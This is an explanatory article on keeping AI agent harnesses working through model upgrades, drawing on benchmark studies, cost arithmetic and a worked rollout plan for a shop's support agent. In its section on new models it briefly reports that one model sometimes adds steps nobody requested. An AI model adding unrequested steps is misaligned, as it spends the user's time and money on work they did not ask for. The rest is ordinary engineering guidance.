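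Advice can differ even between models of the same generation. The Opus 5 guide recommends deleting instructions to verify work, because the model already does this unprompted and the instructions make it check too much. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends explicit instructions to check work at regular intervals, using separate agents with fresh contexts. This advice is for long runs, so it doesn't fully conflict with the Opus 5 guide, but a harness that serves both models may need different instructions for each.

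The Fable 5 guide also warns that showing the model how many tokens remain can occasionally make it cut its work short. LangChain's time-budget warnings helped an older model from another company, but similar warnings might lead Fable 5 to stop early.

New models also bring new problems, so an upgrade can require additions to the harness. Opus 5 writes longer replies than earlier Opus models and sometimes adds steps nobody requested. The shop might delete its instruction to double-check replies and add one to keep them short. These guides don't publish the measurements behind the tendencies they describe, so a team should test each recommendation on its own tasks.

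### Models that suit one harness

A trained model can perform worse outside the harness it trained in. *CoTrace* tested a fine-tuned model on the 300 repair tasks of SWE-bench Lite. In mini-swe-agent, a simple harness from another group, the model solved 24.7%. In the harness that had developed alongside it, the same model solved 35.0%, and the number of attempts that ended without a patch fell from 155 to 64. A team that trains a model this way and then switches harnesses could lose much of the benefit of that training.

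In a 2026 study, companies' own harnesses did not always score best with their models. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Code was the best harness for Claude Opus 5 on two of three benchmarks, but OpenHands beat it by five tasks out of 63 on the third. OpenAI's Codex was never the best harness for GPT-6 Astra, though it trailed by only two to five points, which is within noise.

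Other differences were much larger. The table shows tasks solved out of 63 on Terminal-Bench 4.

| Model | OpenHands | Pi |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 38 |

The traces suggest why models need different things from a harness. Pi's shell has no time limit by default. GPT-6 Astra usually set its own limits, but 34 runs in Pi across two of the benchmarks hung on a command that never returned. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats a failing action. It ended 55 runs this way, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 was repeating an edit call with a missing input. Kimi K3's best results on all three benchmarks were in openJiuwen, a more protective harness.

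A team that changes its model should test the new model in a few other harnesses too, and compare costs as well as scores. GPT-6 Astra solved 60.3% of the Terminal-Bench tasks in the Pi harness at $4.66 per task, and 52.4% in DeepSeek's harness at $19.94 per task.

A harness found by automatic search can also fail to suit a new model. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) developed harnesses for agents that repair security flaws. The harness built for Muse-Glimmer-30B raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate by 24.5 points but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 12.2. Gemma gained 32.2 points from a harness built for it.

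Other results are more encouraging. *MemoHarness* (2026) tuned a harness with GPT-5.3-Codex and ran it unchanged on six other models. All six improved, by 0.098 on average. The individual gains are uncertain because the scores seem to come from only 18 tasks, but all six would improve by luck only about one time in 64. In the AHE paper's tests, the AHE harness also helped every other model. An old harness is therefore a sensible starting point for a new model, as long as the team also checks whether the model does better without it.

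### Re-tuning a harness or repeating a fine-tune

A fine-tune is a set of changes to one model's weights, and the team generally can't copy those changes into a different base model.

| | Harness | Fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| What carries over to a new model | Instructions, code, tasks and verifiers | Tasks and verifiers, but not the trained weights |
| First test | Run the old harness on the new model the same day | Run the untrained new model, then train it again |
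| Size of a repeat | A few hundred training episodes in *Reinforcement Building* | Often tens of thousands of rollouts |
| Main risk | Old parts that no longer suit the model | New training settings, and new losses in other skills |

Frequent upgrades also leave less time to recover the cost of training. In the earlier example, a shop with 4,800 conversations a day needed 208 days to recover $10,000. If it moved to a better base model every six months, it would never break even. At 8,000 conversations a day, it would recover the money in 89 days and save about another $10,000 before the next upgrade. But a team that holds its own copy of the weights can skip an upgrade, whereas a team that uses a paid service may eventually have to switch because the provider withdraws the old model.

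A fine-tuned model can also become outdated when only the harness changes. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026), a report on the TaoLive digital avatar agent, describes a business whose staff add skills every week and revise prompts as problems appear. A model that has memorized one version of the harness soon has to work with a different one. The report's remedy is to vary the tools, skills and prompts during training, and to penalize the model for calling a tool that is no longer available. For the shop, that would mean training on refund tools with different names and inputs, so that the model learns to read the current description.

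*Harness-Zero* (2026) suggests replacing some harness code with a second agent. Fixed code applies the same rule to every model, but an agent can read guidance, watch the work and decide whether to step in. This could reduce re-tuning after a model upgrade, though the second agent also uses tokens and can make mistakes.

### Do gains build up over successive rounds?

Most studies improve a harness once, on a fixed set of tasks. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, July 2026) tested what happens when new tasks arrive and the same method has to improve the agent again. It compared GEPA, which could edit only prompts in this test, with Meta-Harness and RELAI-VCL. All three authors work at RELAI.ai, which makes RELAI-VCL.

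RELAI-VCL can edit prompts, tools, memory and code. During the search, it rejects any edit that improves new tasks by breaking ones the agent could already do. Each method had 200 rollouts to improve the same GPT-5.5 agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2. The researchers then added ten more hard tasks, tested the agents, gave each method another 200 rollouts to improve them, and tested them again. They ran each task twice.

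| Method | First 12 tasks, after round one | All 22 tasks, before round two | All 22 tasks, after round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta-Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

RELAI-VCL and GEPA both improved in the second round, but only RELAI-VCL had already beaten the original agent on the 22 tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that only RELAI-VCL's gains build up.

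The evidence for that ranking is weak. Each score comes from 44 attempts at 22 tasks, and the standard error of a difference between two scores is about ten points. RELAI-VCL gained two successes in the second round and finished two ahead of GEPA. Its 20-point lead over the original agent is about two standard errors, but by then its search had used all 22 tasks. By subtraction, Meta-Harness succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on the ten new tasks before round two, and RELAI-VCL succeeded in 13.

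The edits are more informative. GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195, and much of the new text was lessons about particular tasks. Such lessons help little when the tasks change, which is consistent with GEPA's low score on the 22 tasks before it had searched on them. Meta-Harness could have avoided its decline from 68.2% by keeping its existing harness, because every candidate in its second round did worse.

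The rule against regressions may well help, but this experiment can't separate its effect from that of RELAI-VCL's wider choice of edits. Running RELAI-VCL without the rule would test whether the rule helps.

Successive rounds can also build on a mistake. In Xu's experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna edited its own harness and added a step that deletes old conversation history. Runs became longer because the agent had lost information it needed. Luna treated the longer runs as pointless repetition and cut the history further over the next three rounds, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. In some tasks the harness deleted the user's request, and the agent inspected its surroundings until time ran out. The final harness scored 9.23 points below the original. A team can catch such a decline by comparing each new version with both the original harness and the previous version.

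### When additions make old tasks fail

Harnesses also grow because teams add tools for new purposes. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measured whether this growth disrupts earlier work. The benchmark has 802 tasks in business software and professional computer work, arranged into 17 streams that each add only one kind of capability: tools, written skills or specialist agents.

A stream has three to six stages. The first stage offers the capabilities that most tasks need, and later stages add rarer ones without removing any. Each task enters at the first stage that has every capability it needs. The researchers then repeat the older tasks with the larger harness. Because the model and the tasks stay the same, any consistent drop in performance must come from the added capabilities.

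They measure the loss with *backward transfer*. For the tasks that entered at stage *i*, let *n<sub>i</sub>* be their number, *a<sub>i</sub>* the success rate at that stage, and *b<sub>i</sub>* the success rate at the final stage. Adding up over every stage except the last gives

$$\text{backward transfer} = \frac{\sum_i n_i\,(b_i - a_i)}{\sum_i n_i}$$

Suppose the shop's agent starts with 20 refund tasks at 60% success and later gains ten delivery tasks at 40%. After the shop adds tools for subscriptions, success on refunds falls to 50% and deliveries stay at 40%. Backward transfer is then (20 × −10 + 10 × 0) / 30, or −6.7 points. The average starting rate was 53.3%, so the agent lost 12.5% of its earlier success.

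The worst result in the benchmark was −34.7%, when Codex running GPT-5 had to delegate professional computer work to a growing pool of specialist agents. This must be a relative loss, because Codex passed only about 5% of those tasks overall. If Codex started near that rate on the older tasks, it lost less than two percentage points, or one or two tasks in a hundred, which is too few to establish a severe effect. The worst results for tools and skills were −5.3% and −4.0%.

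The traces from the business tasks partly explain why agents failed tasks they had solved before. They more often failed because they had stopped calling a specialist the task needed than because they had called an irrelevant new one.

Additions can also help overall. On 454 business tasks, GPT-5 passed 30.2% with the full set of tools and 26.0% with only the tools listed as necessary for each task, though it used 2.8 times as many tokens with the full set. GitHub's agent improved when it was shown fewer tools, but it could still open the hidden ones, whereas GPT-5, when restricted, had no access to tools outside the list.

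Automatic improvement did not reliably solve the problem. On the professional tasks with growing tool sets, updates from GEPA and Meta-Harness improved results on older tasks but lowered success on newly added ones, by 28.5% and 11.1% respectively. A team that adds a tool should therefore report old and new tasks separately, since a loss in either group may not show up in an average.

### Keeping the tests useful

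A test is *saturated* when every recent version passes it. Trivedy recommends regularly removing saturated tests instead of only adding new ones. Suppose the shop has 200 tests and every version passes 150 of them. Only the other 50 help show which version is better. If the shop uses its 200 rollouts on those 50, it can run each test four times and halve the error due to run-to-run variation.

Some saturated tests should stay because they detect serious failures. Trivedy keeps a subset that the agent should always pass and treats a sudden failure in it as suspicious. For the shop, this set would include false complaints, customers who fail the identity check, and every past error that cost real money. One failure does not prove a regression, because an agent that passes each of 40 tests 99% of the time will fail at least one in about a third of full runs. The team should therefore rerun a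 failed test several times before it blocks a release.

The shop can store the other saturated tests and run them once for each new model, since a new model may fail at something every version of the old one could do.

Held-out tasks become less useful over time for a different reason. Each time a team uses scores on these tasks to choose between versions, it fits the harness to the tasks a little. The shop can avoid this by replacing its held-out complaints with recent ones every few months. Each time, it should run the current harness on both the old and new sets, so that nobody mistakes a lower score caused by harder complaints for a worse agent.

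### A maintenance cycle for one model upgrade

Suppose a shop with 8,000 conversations a day and 1,000 held-out complaints wants to switch to a newer model. The shop's harness includes a second agent that checks each reply, a step that starts a fresh context in long conversations, and worked examples for the refund policy. The refund tool also blocks payments to customers whose identity is unverified.

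To rerun the baseline, the team runs the old and new models in the unchanged harness. This measures what the model contributes, which *Code as Agent Harness* recommends separating from improvements in the harness. The team also sorts the tasks into fixed, regressed, still failing and still passing, as Park and colleagues do after each harness edit. It reads the traces of the regressed tasks first.

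**The team removes parts one at a time**, but keeps the identity check in place throughout. A safety control matters in rare cases that barely affect an average score, so an unchanged average is no reason to remove it. The results for the other parts might look like this.

| Version | Correct | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, full harness | 80.0% | $0.020 |
| New model, full harness | 85.0% | $0.027 |
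| New model, no checking agent | 85.3% | $0.018 |
| New model, no fresh contexts | 84.8% | $0.025 |
| New model, no worked examples | 81.9% | $0.026 |
| New model, no checking agent or fresh contexts | 85.1% | $0.016 |

The six runs cost about $130 in total. If two versions get different results on 60 of the 1,000 complaints, the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points. The worked examples are clearly worth keeping. The other two parts look unnecessary, and removing both together does no visible harm (last row).

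**A smaller harness can save money but cause more mistakes.** The smaller harness would save $88 a day, but the test can't rule out a 1.4-point drop in the success rate, which would mean 112 more mistakes a day. If each mistake costs the shop more than about 80 cents, that drop would cancel the saving. The team can run more tests, or keep the parts until it has better evidence.

**The team releases the change gradually.** It first runs the fixed regression set, then sends 5% of conversations to the new model with the smaller harness for a day. Those 400 conversations are enough to reveal a serious fault but not a small decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 1.4 points, the shop needs more than 10,000 scored conversations for each version, which takes about three days with traffic split equally. Staff can't grade that many, so the shop might count customers who contact it again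 about the same problem, and have people grade a few hundred conversations to check that this count is a reliable measure.

Before the release, the team decides which results would make it roll back, for example any refund to an unverified customer or a clear rise in repeat contacts. It stores each model with its harness and restores both together, because the old model may still need the checking agent and the fresh contexts. The team should also find out when the provider plans to withdraw the old model, since rolling back will no longer be possible after that date.
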